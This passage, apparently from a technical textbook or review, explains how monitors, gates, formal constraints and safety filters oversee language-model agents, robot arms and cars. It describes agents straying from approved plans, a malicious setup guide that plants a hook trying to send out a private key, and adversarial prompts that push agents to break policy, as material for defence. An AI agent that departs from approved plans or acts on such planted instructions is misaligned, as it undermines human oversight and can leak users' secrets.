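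The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built records which data went into each file. In scripted tests, it detected 69 of 80 violations of this kind, or 86%. When they removed its memory of earlier steps, it detected 16, or 20%. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how such a memory works at each call. The monitor pauses the call, computes what the recorded state would be after it, and checks that state against the rules. If the state passes, the call executes and the monitor saves the new state. Otherwise, the monitor discards the update and sends the agent the reason.

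Memory helps only if the designers know which combinations are dangerous. *SciTrace* (2026) examined runs of a scientific research agent in which a tool monitor had approved every call but a language model judged the whole run unsafe. A check that compared the sequence of calls with known dangerous patterns caught 78.8% of these runs. A series of small changes may not match any known pattern. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) describes how an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G network could take it from the emergency services a little at a time. Each change passes its local check, but together the changes leave the service unable to recover within the required time.

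The same problem can occur with the arm. Forty gentle commands can push a mug off the table without any of them exceeding the speed limit, so a check on the speed of each command would not detect the problem. A check on the positions of the hand and the mug would.

### Checking too high

A reviewer who approves a whole plan can consider its steps in combination, but the policy may not follow the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans and then act one step at a time with the plan available to them. The share of runs that completed the planned steps in order ranged from 12% to 68%, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The share was lower for longer plans. For one model on a set of web tasks, it fell from 39% for plans of four or five steps to 6% for plans of more than ten. The scoring allowed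 extra actions between the planned ones, so a run that counted as faithful could still include actions that a reviewer of the plan would not have seen.

Departing from a plan is often sensible, because the agent learns things that the plan's author didn't know. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of software-repair agents that had instructions to follow a standard four-phase plan or a variation on it. Some agents changed their approach according to the difficulty of the problem. Following the standard plan was nevertheless associated with more successful repairs, and repeating it to the agent every five steps reduced violations. But the agent can still ignore a reminder, because it is only text.

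Approval of a plan is binding only if other software enforces it on the agent. Oota and colleagues did this with programs that controlled the order of execution to match the type of plan the model had chosen. On a set of simulated household tasks, success rose from 48% to 92%, so enforcement need not make an agent less useful. In the shop, a supervisor could similarly approve "one refund of £80 to this customer's original card", and the gate would refuse any refund that differed. A changed plan would then need new approval. No such comparison is available on the arm for "put the blue mugs in the carton", because an enormous number of motions fit that instruction, some of them dangerous, and an operator who approves the job hasn't approved any particular one.

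Another option is to wait for more evidence before deciding. Hempel and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that follows a setup guide from the web. One step in the guide is to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the code. This hook is malicious, but many legitimate projects use hooks, so refusing them all would break ordinary work. Their monitor puts the hook in a copy of the files that only the agent can use, and lets the agent continue. When the hook runs and tries to send out a private key, the monitor blocks the transmission. The judge then has evidence of what the hook does and discards the hook.

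On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, this system reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7% and performed about as well as an unprotected agent on harmless tasks. A stricter version that refused every doubtful action completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks and was no more secure. The method works only when software can hold back an action's effects, as it can with a change to a file or an outgoing message. It doesn't work for the arm, which can't try a movement on a copy of the table first.

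### The time budget

A check can prevent an effect only if

time to gather information + time to decide + time to stop the action < time until the effect

Software checks can be quick. The monitor in *Kairos* adds about 2 milliseconds to a file operation, He and Yu report a median of 12.4 milliseconds for their prototype, and the memory-keeping monitor of Hossain and colleagues takes a median of 24. All three figures are below the 50 milliseconds between the arm's commands, but half of all checks take longer than the median, and one that takes 60 milliseconds finishes after the next command is due. The arm's designer therefore needs a limit on the slowest check, not just a typical time, and a fallback for when a check exceeds that limit.

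People need far longer. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or deny actions that a software agent proposed. The median decision took 16.3 seconds when they saw only a short description, and 38.6 seconds when they also had the user's original instructions and a full log. In 16.3 seconds, the arm receives 326 commands. If the arm waited for approval of each command, a movement that normally takes five seconds would take 27 minutes, and each command would be based on an image 16 seconds old. Approving commands in chunks of 16 would give a person only 0.8 seconds per decision, which is still much too short.

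Watching the arm with a hand on the stop button is more realistic, but the operator still has limited time to react. If an operator takes a second to notice a problem and press the button, an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels 25 centimetres before it begins to brake. With a speed cap of 5 centimetres a second, it travels 5 centimetres. The cap gives the operator some chance of stopping a bad movement in time, though it doesn't prevent any particular bad command.

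### Assigning each action

The inventory and the time budget together suggest a rule for assigning actions:

1. If a written rule can decide the case with the information and time available, a machine check decides it.
2. If the case needs judgement and the action can wait, a person decides it.
3. If neither applies, the designer removes the action from the policy's powers, or slows it down until a machine or a person can decide.

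The rule works best on parts of an action. "Issue a refund" doesn't fit neatly under any one heading, but a designer can split it by amount and destination. Applied to the running examples, with invented limits, the rule gives something like this:

| Action | Where the safeguard goes | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a record | Database permissions | Machine: only the record of the customer in this conversation |
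| Send a routine reply | Gate before sending | Machine: correct recipient, no card numbers |
| Send a reply that promises compensation | Queue of drafts | Person |
| Refund up to £50 in total this month, to the original card | Gate before the payment service | Machine: checks the running total |
| Larger refund to the original card | Same gate | Person: the request waits |
| Refund to any other account | The refund tool itself | Removed: the tool has no field for an account number |
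| Delete an account | Gate, then a 30-day delay | Slowed: the account is locked at first, and a person confirms the deletion |
| Move the hand inside the fence | Between the policy and the motors | Machine: checks every command |
| Close the gripper | Motor controller | Machine: limits the force |
| Pick up an object the cameras can't identify | Before the hand descends | Person: the arm waits with its gripper empty |
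| Move at full speed with someone inside the fence | Sensor on the fence's door | Removed: opening the door stops the arm |

The same arm has actions under all three headings. A person can't judge its velocity commands but can judge whether an unfamiliar object belongs in the carton, because the arm can wait safely above the tray. Waiting doesn't guarantee that the person will decide correctly.

Some cases turn out to need judgement only after the check has run. The monitor of Hossain and colleagues therefore returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". In their tests it blocked unknown cases along with violations, which reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent finished to 76.7% when the monitor's records were incomplete. They suggest sending unknown cases to a person instead, with a note of what evidence is missing. This follows the assignment rule as long as the action can wait and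 the reviewer can keep up with the number of cases.

Removing an action also has drawbacks. The agent in the table can't refund a customer who has since closed the account behind the original card, so a member of staff has to issue the refund. It therefore makes sense to look for a way to slow an action before deciding to remove it. Often a small change is enough, such as saving a reply as a draft or locking an account before deleting it.

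The rule is hardest to apply to actions that can't be delayed or removed, such as a car's braking. No written rule decides every case correctly, a passenger has no time to judge, and a car without brakes is worse than one that sometimes brakes wrongly. The designer has to rely on an imperfect machine check and change the conditions in which the car operates, for example by lowering its top speed or keeping it off certain roads.

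## Writing a constraint that can be checked

An automated check can enforce only rules that software can evaluate from the information it has. "Don't hurt anyone" doesn't qualify, because no sensor can detect an injury before it happens. Someone has to turn the hazard into a condition on measurable quantities, and several of the choices involved are easy to get wrong.

### From a hazard to a rule

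Suppose a person might reach into the carton while the arm is packing. An engineer could write a rule in four steps, here with invented figures:

1. Name the harm. The arm's hand strikes the person while it is moving.
2. Choose quantities the system can observe. The arm can measure the force of a blow only after the blow lands, so the engineer uses the hand's speed and its distance from the nearest part of a person that the cameras detect.
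3. State the forbidden condition. The distance must never reach zero while the speed is above zero.
4. State the assumptions. The arm moves at up to 1 metre a second, starts to brake within 0.1 seconds of a person coming too close, and then loses 5 metres a second of speed every second. People move their hands at up to 2 metres a second. The cameras miss nobody.

At full speed, the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop and travels 20 centimetres in that time, while a person's hand can travel 60 centimetres towards it. The check must therefore make the arm brake as soon as anyone comes within 80 centimetres. At a quarter of full speed, about 33 centimetres is enough.

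An engineer who assumed that people stand still would have calculated 20 centimetres for full speed, and that number would not have looked wrong. The assumptions should therefore be listed with the rule. If somebody later fits a faster motor or a slower camera, the 80 centimetres no longer holds, and people can only see why from that list.

### Forms a rule can take

The simplest form is a forbidden region of states. For the arm, it is

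F = {s : d(s) = 0 and v(s) > 0}

where d is the distance to the nearest person and v is the hand's speed. An arm can be outside F and still be certain to enter it. At full speed, 10 centimetres from someone who is standing still, it can no longer stop in time. The check therefore has to keep the arm inside the *safe set*, the states from which some available action can still keep the system out of harm. The 80-centimetre rule does this for an arm at full speed, as long as its assumptions hold.

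Forbidden regions suit physical limits, where the current state contains everything the check needs. Whether the shop's agent may issue a refund depends on what happened earlier. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, can express this:

¬refund W verified

Here ¬ means "not" and W means "weak until". No refund may happen until the shop has verified the customer's identity, and if it never does, no refund may happen at all. To apply the rule, the gate needs only one bit of memory, which changes from 0 to 1 when verification succeeds.

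A third form limits the average cost of a run. It comes from *constrained Markov decision processes*. A Markov decision process is a model of repeated decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the constrained version, training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ B

where c is the cost at each step, E is the average over runs, and B is a budget. Suppose the cost is the money the shop loses to wrongful refunds, and the budget is £2 a conversation. One policy loses £1 in every conversation. Another loses nothing in 9,999 conversations and £15,000 in the next. The second policy averages £1.50, so both are within budget, and training will choose the second if it earns slightly more reward.

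The budget B does limit how often such disasters can happen. If costs are never negative, the chance that a run loses at least L is at most B/L, which for a loss of £15,000 is 1 in 7,500. A shop with 75,000 conversations a year could still lose £15,000 ten times a year and stay within the budget. Limiting the average is reasonable for small, frequent harms such as wear on the gripper, but poor for injuries, because it permits some of them.

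Designers can instead limit the probability that a run contains any violation. This stops a policy from offsetting one terrible run with thousands that do little harm, but it still allows violations at the stated rate. The same limit is looser when it applies to each step rather than to the whole run. If each command has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a violation and the arm receives 72,000 commands an hour, the chance of at least one violation in an hour could be as high as 7.2%. To rule out even one £15,000 refund, the shop needs a cap on each refund.

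### A following distance for cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that combines a physical limit with explicit assumptions about other people. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The rules are meant to keep the car from *causing* a crash. They do not aim to prevent every crash, because a car in the middle lane of a motorway, surrounded by other cars, has no action that guarantees nobody will hit it, and it can avoid such situations only by not driving. This narrower goal follows the legal duty of care, under which drivers may assume that others behave within reasonable limits.

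For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

or zero if this is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v₁ and v₂. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during its response time ρ if, at worst, it is still accelerating at rate a. The third term is its stopping distance after that, if it brakes at rate b, the gentlest braking the rule allows. The last term is the distance the front car covers while braking at rate B, the hardest braking the rule assumes.

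Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values to regulators, so the ones here are only illustrative. Both cars travel at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The terms are then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Values above | 40 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 57 m |
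| The front car can brake at 10 | 45 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 65 m |
| The rear car is on ice and can brake only at 1 | 206 m |

When the gap becomes shorter than the minimum, RSS requires the rear car to make a *proper response*. During the response time it may accelerate at no more than a, and then it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction, since the car starts with a safe gap and each response to an unsafe gap ends without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also verifies the distance rules formally. The constraint layer doesn't need to forecast the traffic, because the condition depends only on current quantities. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, treats this as the crucial feature, and adds that nobody can guarantee future safety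 without assumptions about other vehicles.

The rear car cannot measure B. If the rule assumes 8 and the car in front brakes at 10, a 40-metre gap is about 5 metres too short in the worst case, and the proof no longer applies. Assuming that the front car can stop instantly would make the rule safe behind any car, but as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, this treats every moving car as a parked one and prevents traffic from flowing normally. Choosing B therefore means deciding how much risk is reasonable, which is why they want regulators to choose it.

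The rear car's own braking is uncertain too. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that the range of conditions on real roads makes it hard to keep a car safe while leaving it free enough to be useful. For example, a car that always kept the distance required on ice would leave 206 metres on a dry road (see table), and other drivers would keep pulling into the gap.

RSS also shows how to write rules that work together. The car calculates a limit on its acceleration for each nearby vehicle, then obeys the strictest one. This works because every limit is a maximum, so obeying the lowest satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider adding a rule that a car must speed up slightly when another approaches fast from behind. If the vehicle ahead braked at the same time, the car would have to brake and accelerate at once.

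### Which rules a gate can enforce

A gate's decision can depend on past events and the proposed action, but not on what the agent will do next. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that any mechanism that monitors a program and halts it before a violation can therefore enforce only *safety properties*. A safety property is a rule whose every violation happens at a definite step and cannot be undone by later steps. "No refund before verification" is one, because the violation happens at the moment of the refund. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending a message after it has read a file.

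"Every customer who pays eventually receives the goods" is not a safety property, because a monitor can't detect a violation at any step. However long the customer has waited, the goods might still arrive.

Adding a deadline makes the delivery requirement a safety property, because the violation is definite once seven days pass without a delivery. But a gate still can't enforce it. Schneider explains why with a similar rule, that no user may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource: the monitor can stop the program, but it can't stop time from passing. Refusing the arm's commands doesn't stop a person from moving either, which is why the 80-centimetre rule allows for the person's movement while the arm brakes.

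Some rules can't be judged from one run. For example, an agent's replies leak a secret if they would have changed had the secret been different. A monitor can enforce only a stricter substitute, such as "send nothing outside the company after reading the secret", which also blocks harmless messages. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule never violates a safety property but may forbid acceptable behaviour.

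Ray, in *What Can Be Enforced?* (July 2026), therefore asks for more than safety. His gate must never let a violation through, and must never interfere with an agent that is following the rule. It can allow, refuse or replace an action before execution, but can't undo one afterwards. Theorem 1 of the paper assumes that the gate can look up certain facts without error. In plain words, the gate can then enforce a rule exactly if and only if two conditions hold:

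- The rule is a safety property.
- The gate's memory and the facts available to it are enough to tell which histories are still acceptable.

A daily cap on transfers to each recipient meets both conditions if the gate has a reliable clock, because the gate only has to keep one running total per recipient per day. For the rule "After the user revokes access, send nothing", the gate only has to keep one bit recording whether access has been revoked.

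Ray's counterexample is the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When an agent proposes a payment, the gate can't distinguish an agent that will confirm from one that won't, so either decision is wrong for one of them. If the gate allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, and nobody can reverse the payment. If the gate refuses, it may interfere with an agent that would have confirmed. Replacing the payment with another action doesn't solve the problem either.

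A more powerful mechanism could hold the payment until the agent sends the confirmation, then release both. This works only if the confirmation doesn't depend on the payment. If the confirmation has to quote the bank's reference number, neither will ever be released.

Changing the rule is usually easier. The shop could forbid a second payment while the first is unconfirmed, which is a safety property and leaves at most one payment unconfirmed. Or the payment tool could send the confirmation itself, so that confirmation no longer depends on the policy.

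The theorem doesn't cover delays and retries, which a working gate has to handle. It also doesn't apply as it stands when the gate has to rely on a fallible classifier, for example to decide whether an email contains personal information.

### Translating written instructions

Most companies already have rules written in ordinary language. Language models can translate these into formal notation, and the result usually looks right. But a model asked to translate "no refund before identity is verified" might write "every refund is eventually followed by verification". That formula would be well formed and include both events, but it would let a fraudster take the money before verification. A gate also couldn't enforce the formula, by Ray's theorem.

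*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, identifies writing a checkable constraint as the main bottleneck in giving agents formal guarantees. Its clearest figures come from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating plain descriptions into a planning language. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced valid code 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%. A checker that tests an agent's plan against a wrong translation may report no violation when the plan is dangerous, which Dantas and colleagues call false assurance.

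These percentages are weak evidence about today's systems. They come from an earlier survey and a single benchmark, which tests planning problems rather than safety rules. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as very low, as they do for seven of their nine main claims, so further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. Only one person screened the original studies for the review, and a repeat of the search four months later found just 13 of the 38 studies. It also found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed. Still, the gap between valid and correct code is a good reason to check a translation's meaning separately. The review found no study with an error rate for meaning below 10% across open-ended tasks.

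Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tried to build that check into the translation. They work at Sondera, which makes the software that enforces the resulting rules. Their pipeline gives a language model the agent's instructions, descriptions of its tools, and the company's written policy. The model writes rules in Cedar, Amazon Web Services' open-source language for access rules. A conventional program then checks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, while a second language model compares the meaning of the rules with the original text. The first model uses the results of both checks to revise the rules.

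Mondl and colleagues tested their pipeline on recorded runs of agents that work with medical records. An earlier team had written a policy of 88 rules for these agents and hand-coded 23 of them. No run violated any of those 23 with the code in place. Mondl and colleagues replayed the runs through their own rules, which blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 adversarial runs, where the prompts tried to manipulate the agent into breaking the policy. They conclude that their rules cover more of the policy, but some of that coverage came from constraints that a model copied from the earlier team's code, not from translating the policy.

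The block rate alone can't show that the rules are good, because a gate that refused every change would score 100%. Across the three versions of the ordinary test, the Cedar rules blocked 94–100% of runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before a change. A live agent might have asked for confirmation after the first refusal and then carried on, but these runs were recorded, so the agent couldn't respond to a refusal. Mondl and colleagues say they measured coverage rather than usefulness, so the results don't show how many of the refusals were false blocks.

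### How a correct-looking rule fails

A cheap way to find mistakes is to write down some short histories, decide what should happen in each, and compare that with what the rule does. Schneider recommends testing of this kind, as well as deriving a rule's consequences and building a prototype. For the rule ¬refund W verified, applied to one conversation, the tests might look like this:

| History | What the shop wants | What the gate does |
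|---|---|---|
| Ana proves her identity, then gets a refund | Allow | Allows |
| Ana asks for a refund without proving her identity | Refuse | Refuses |
| Ana proves her identity, then the agent refunds Ben | Refuse | Allows |
| The agent sends an unverified customer a £50 voucher | Refuse | Allows |
| A clerk verified Ana by phone but didn't record it | Allow | Refuses |

The shop can easily prevent the refund to Ben by applying the rule to each customer separately: ¬refund(c) W verified(c), for every customer c. The voucher is a hazard the rule doesn't cover. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way to send one, so the shop should check its definition of "refund" against the action inventory.

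Lists of forbidden cases are especially likely to leave something out. Comments in the published Cedar rules describe two earlier versions with this problem. One listed the purposes for which an agent must not open a patient's records, so it accepted unlisted purposes such as "research" or "audit". The new version accepts only "patient care". The other was meant to stop agents from retrieving too many records at once, but it listed particular numbers and so missed requests for 75 or 1,000. The new version refuses any number above 50.

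Ana's phone call is a different problem, because the rule depends on a fact the gate can't check. The medical policy has many such terms. Four of its eight sections produced no Cedar rules because they concern matters such as how the agent presents itself and reasons about a case. Other terms became rules only by substituting something Cedar could check. For example, before an agent prescribes a drug, the user must confirm that somebody has reviewed the patient's allergies. Cedar doesn't store the conversation, so separate code looks for an earlier message that matches a pattern based on words such as "allergy", "checked" and "none". A pattern like this may also match "I haven't checked her allergies", in which case Cedar would apply the rule correctly but to false information.

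A check for contradictions within a set of rules also cannot find contradictions between those rules and the original policy. An earlier Cedar rule refused every urgent order, although the written policy allowed one if the user had asked for it. The rule was consistent with the others and more cautious than the policy, so it could easily have seemed correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a similar example from driving. A car that changes lanes only when no other driver would have to adjust speed sounds considerate, but in most countries it would block traffic.

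Mondl and colleagues report from field testing that developers tend to switch protections off entirely when the rules make an agent much less useful, though they give no figures for how often this happens. If a gate holds up 49 harmless refunds a month and staff have to release each one by hand, disabling it saves work immediately, while the fraud it would have stopped may not appear for weeks. The histories that a rule must allow therefore deserve as much care as those it must refuse, and the best source of histories to allow is the shop's ordinary work.

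## Enforcing constraints on robots and vehicles

Blocking a command to a moving machine has a physical effect, so a safety filter needs more than a rule for rejecting unsafe commands. Hsu and colleagues divide the filter into a *monitor* that tests whether a proposed action is safe, a fallback, and an *intervention rule* that determines what the machine does when an action fails the test.

The monitor passes an action only if the fallback could still keep the machine out of the forbidden region afterwards. Suppose the machine starts in a state where the fallback works. Every action that passes leads to another such state, and if an action fails, the machine can carry out the fallback, which is already known to work from the current state. The machine therefore never enters the forbidden region, whatever the policy outputs. Hsu and colleagues prove this as a theorem and derive the guarantees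 of several well-known filters from it. The fallback has to remain available even if it never runs.

The theorem requires a model of how the machine responds to commands, with correct bounds on the model's errors. It also doesn't protect a machine that starts in a state where the fallback can't keep it safe.

### A car approaching an obstacle

A car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 11.2 metres away. It can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, and it receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. The policy commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The fallback is full braking.

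If the car accelerates at a for one step, it covers 1 + 0.005a metres and reaches a speed of 10 + 0.1a. It can then still stop in time if

1 + 0.005a + (10 + 0.1a)² / 10 ≤ 11.2

The largest a that satisfies this is about 0.97, so the filter replaces the policy's acceleration of 2 with 0.97. At 2, the car would have needed 11.41 metres to stop and would have hit the obstacle at about 1.5 metres a second, even with full braking from the next step onwards.

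Suppose the sensor reads 11.2 metres but the obstacle is only 10.7 metres away. The filter allows the same 0.97. The car needs half a metre more than it has to stop, so it hits the obstacle at √(2 × 5 × 0.5), or about 2.2 metres a second. A correct reading at the next step wouldn't prevent the collision, because the car is already due to brake as hard as it can from then on. With the true distance, the filter would have braked at about 1.5 straight away, and the car would have stopped in time.

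If a car's distance sensor can be off by up to half a metre, an engineer can subtract half a metre from every reading, but the car then stops early whenever the sensor is right.

Hsu and colleagues describe a similar filter for a robot in an unmapped building. The filter allows a movement only if the robot could then stop within space that its sensors have confirmed is empty. The proof assumes that empty space stays empty, which isn't true of a warehouse with people in it.

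### Shields computed from a model

The car's filter works because a formula gives its stopping distance. Many systems have no such formula, but a computer can sometimes work out the safe states by going backwards from the forbidden ones. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues did this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), for systems with a finite number of states:

1. The designer lists the states, the actions, and every state that each action might lead to, including through the moves of people or other machines.
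2. The program marks the forbidden states.
3. It marks any state in which every action might lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more.
4. In each remaining state, it keeps only the actions that can't lead to a marked state.

Suppose, for example, that a warehouse cart drives towards a wall at up to 3 cells a step and can change its speed by at most 1 each step. At speed 3 with one free cell ahead, it must move at least 2 cells, so it crashes. With two free cells, it can slow to 2 and reach the wall, but it is then moving too fast to stop and crashes on the next step. The program finds the one-cell state on its first pass and the two-cell state on its second. With three free cells, the cart can avoid a crash only by slowing to 2, then to 1, then stopping, so the shield permits only "slow to 2".

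When the cart is running, the shield looks up the permitted actions in a table. It works without information about the policy, and it can enforce rules about the past if the designer adds the necessary memory to the state. But the table can become very large. Ten objects that can each be in 20 places have about 10 trillion arrangements. A shield therefore works better for deciding whether a cart may enter an aisle than for correcting an arm's velocity.

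### Reachability

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* applies the same backward reasoning to continuous quantities such as position and speed. Each state x begins with a margin g(x), for example its distance from the forbidden region. The program then works backwards in time:

V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) }

Here u is the command, d is a disturbance such as wind or an error in the model, and f gives the next state. The inner minimum takes the worst disturbance, and the maximum picks the best command against it. A state's value is therefore the smallest margin the machine would have from then on under the best commands and the worst disturbances. The program repeats the calculation until the values stop changing.

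States with a value of zero or more form the largest possible safe set, and the best command in each state is the fallback. The filter overrides the policy only when a command could make the value negative, which is the least any filter can interfere while guaranteeing safety under the same model.

Standard methods store the values on a grid. With 100 points per variable, a grid for the car's distance and speed has 10,000 points, and a grid for six variables has a trillion. An arm with seven joints would need 10²⁸ points because each joint has an angle and a speed, which makes 14 variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. Neural networks can approximate the values for larger systems, but this loses the guarantee unless another check verifies the resulting actions as the machine runs.

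### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h is a formula that is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge. The filter requires that

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

For the car, take h to be the distance left over after an emergency stop, which is d − v²/10. It is now 11.2 − 10 = 1.2 metres. The condition works out as a ≤ 0.6α − 5, so the choice of α determines how early the filter acts:

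| α | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|
| 10 | +1.0 |
| 5 | −2.0 |
| 2 | −3.8 |

A small α makes the car brake early and use up its spare distance gradually. With α = 10, the filter allows slightly more than the 0.97 calculated above, and the car ends up 6 millimetres short. The condition assumes the filter can correct the command continuously, but the car holds each command for 0.1 seconds. The version that Hsu and colleagues prove for fixed time steps requires α to be less than 1 divided by the step length, so less than 10 here.

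The car has only one number to adjust, so the filter simply lowers it to the limit. An arm's command has six components of motion, and there may be several obstacles. Each obstacle puts a linear limit on the command, and the filter finds the permitted command closest to the policy's:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to every limit

This is a *quadratic program*, which computers solve quickly and reliably. If the hand is moving diagonally towards a glass, the solution removes some of the motion towards the glass and keeps the motion past it.

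Finding a suitable h is much harder than using one. The obvious choice for the car, the distance d, fails because its rate of change is −v, which the current acceleration doesn't affect, so if the condition is violated, no command can satisfy it. Subtracting the stopping distance from d fixes this because full braking then always satisfies the condition. There is no general method for finding h for complicated machines, especially when their motors are weak.

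### Predictive filters

A predictive filter checks safety at each step instead of mapping the safe set in advance. It searches for a backup plan that begins with the policy's command and ends, within a fixed number of steps, in a small set of states that the designer knows to be safe, such as standing still. If it finds one, it lets the command through. Otherwise it substitutes the closest command that has such a plan.

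The machine doesn't have to follow the plan, because the filter searches again at the next step. The machine can therefore keep working indefinitely without entering the small safe region. If a search fails, the machine can continue with the last plan that worked. The car's filter is the simplest case, since full braking is the only plan it checks.

If the model is uncertain, the filter has to predict a set of possible states and keep them all clear of harm. The set usually grows with each step, which makes the filter more cautious. The search also has to finish on time at every step, which is difficult for complex machines.

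### The Simplex arrangement

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes backing up an advanced controller with a simple, well-tested one that engineers already trust. The advanced controller runs the machine, and a small piece of decision logic switches to the simple one before the machine reaches a state from which the simple one could not recover. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controls used control laws from the older 747.

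This design suits learned policies because the policy serves as the advanced controller, which nobody has to verify. Engineers can retrain it every week, as long as the trusted controller and the switch stay the same. But the policy can operate only in states from which the trusted controller can recover, and a crude controller may recover from very few.

In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues compare a switching filter of this kind with three others on a simulated pendulum that a motor balances upright. The filters must keep the pendulum within 0.3 radians of vertical during six seconds of incoming commands that would push it further. A motionless pendulum at 0.2 radians is inside the limit, but it will fall because gravity exerts a torque of about 4 newton-metres on it and the motor can supply only 3.

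All the filters kept the pendulum within its limits, but they differed in how much they interfered:

| Filter | What the engineer supplies | Result on the pendulum | Main obstacle on larger systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | A trusted controller and the region where it works | Small safe set, with rapid switching at the edge | Crude controllers recover from few states |
| Reachability | A model | Large safe set, less rapid switching | The grid grows exponentially |
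| Barrier function | A model and a valid h | Smooth commands, smaller safe set than reachability | No general way to find h |
| Predictive, 20 steps | A model and a small final safe region | Large safe set, smooth commands | Far more computation at every step |

With a horizon of two steps instead of 20, the predictive filter changed the commands about as much as the switching filter did. Wabersich and colleagues also calculated what an ideal filter with access to all future commands would do. It intervened for about the first two seconds and then let every command through. Real filters rarely have this information, but a policy that outputs actions in chunks provides its next few commands in advance, and a filter could use them.

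### Filters for vision-language-action models

For the robot arm, the hard part is turning camera images into the distances in these formulas. AEGIS, the filter that Hu and colleagues published in December 2025, does this once, at the start of a task. A vision-language model identifies the one object the arm is most likely to hit, based on the instruction and the scene. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras give the positions of points on its surface. The software then fits the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around those points. Another ellipsoid encloses the arm's hand. The barrier function is the gap between the two, and the quadratic program corrects each command in less than half a millisecond.

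Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark of 1,600 simulated runs of 16 household tasks, with an obstacle near the target or in the arm's path. With the hand free to move and rotate, the share of runs without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, because knocking things over often spoils the task. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

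The policy sometimes failed after avoiding an obstacle because the filter had pushed the hand higher than it went in the training data, and the policy behaved erratically from there. This is the compounding problem again, except that the constraint layer causes the first departure from the training data. Training a policy with its filter in place is one possible remedy.

Other groups have since run AEGIS on SafeLIBERO under somewhat different rules, and in each evaluation the robot collided in 27–31% of runs. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to perception errors. AEGIS also guards only the hand, so the forearm can still knock a glass off the table.

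Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, each of which adds a limit to the quadratic program. The filter also follows a moving hazard by tracking patches of its surface in the camera image. On stationary obstacles, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the hand reduced collisions from 31.31% to 25.19%. In six simulated conditions, most of them with moving hazards, the full system gave these results:

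| | Policy alone | AEGIS | Multi-link filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 65.62% | 35.74% | 27.27% |
| Task completed | 62.93% | 62.55% | 61.38% |
| Task completed without collision | 29.35% | 44.90% | 50.43% |

The robot collided significantly less often with the multi-link filter than with AEGIS. It also had more safe completions, but that difference could be due to chance. A collision here means that the hazard moved more than a millimetre, which can happen without the arm touching it. The rate of direct contact fell from 53.85% for the policy alone to 13.17% with the multi-link filter.

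On a real arm, the filter reduced the number of runs with contact from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16, while completed placements fell from 13 to 11. The reduction in contact is large enough to be convincing, although a person carried the hazard, so its movements can't have been identical in the two sets of runs.

The filter runs well within the arm's time limit. On a laptop processor, 99% of its calculations finished within 2.2 milliseconds, while the policy took about 177 milliseconds to produce each chunk of ten commands.

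### What the guarantee leaves out

Agarwal's proof assumes a stationary hazard of known shape, an arm that starts clear of it, and a filter that corrects commands continuously. The real system meets none of these conditions, except perhaps the starting position. It estimates the hazard's shape from camera images, holds each command for 50 milliseconds, and predicts the forearm's motion only approximately. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result and does not claim a continuous guarantee around moving hazards.

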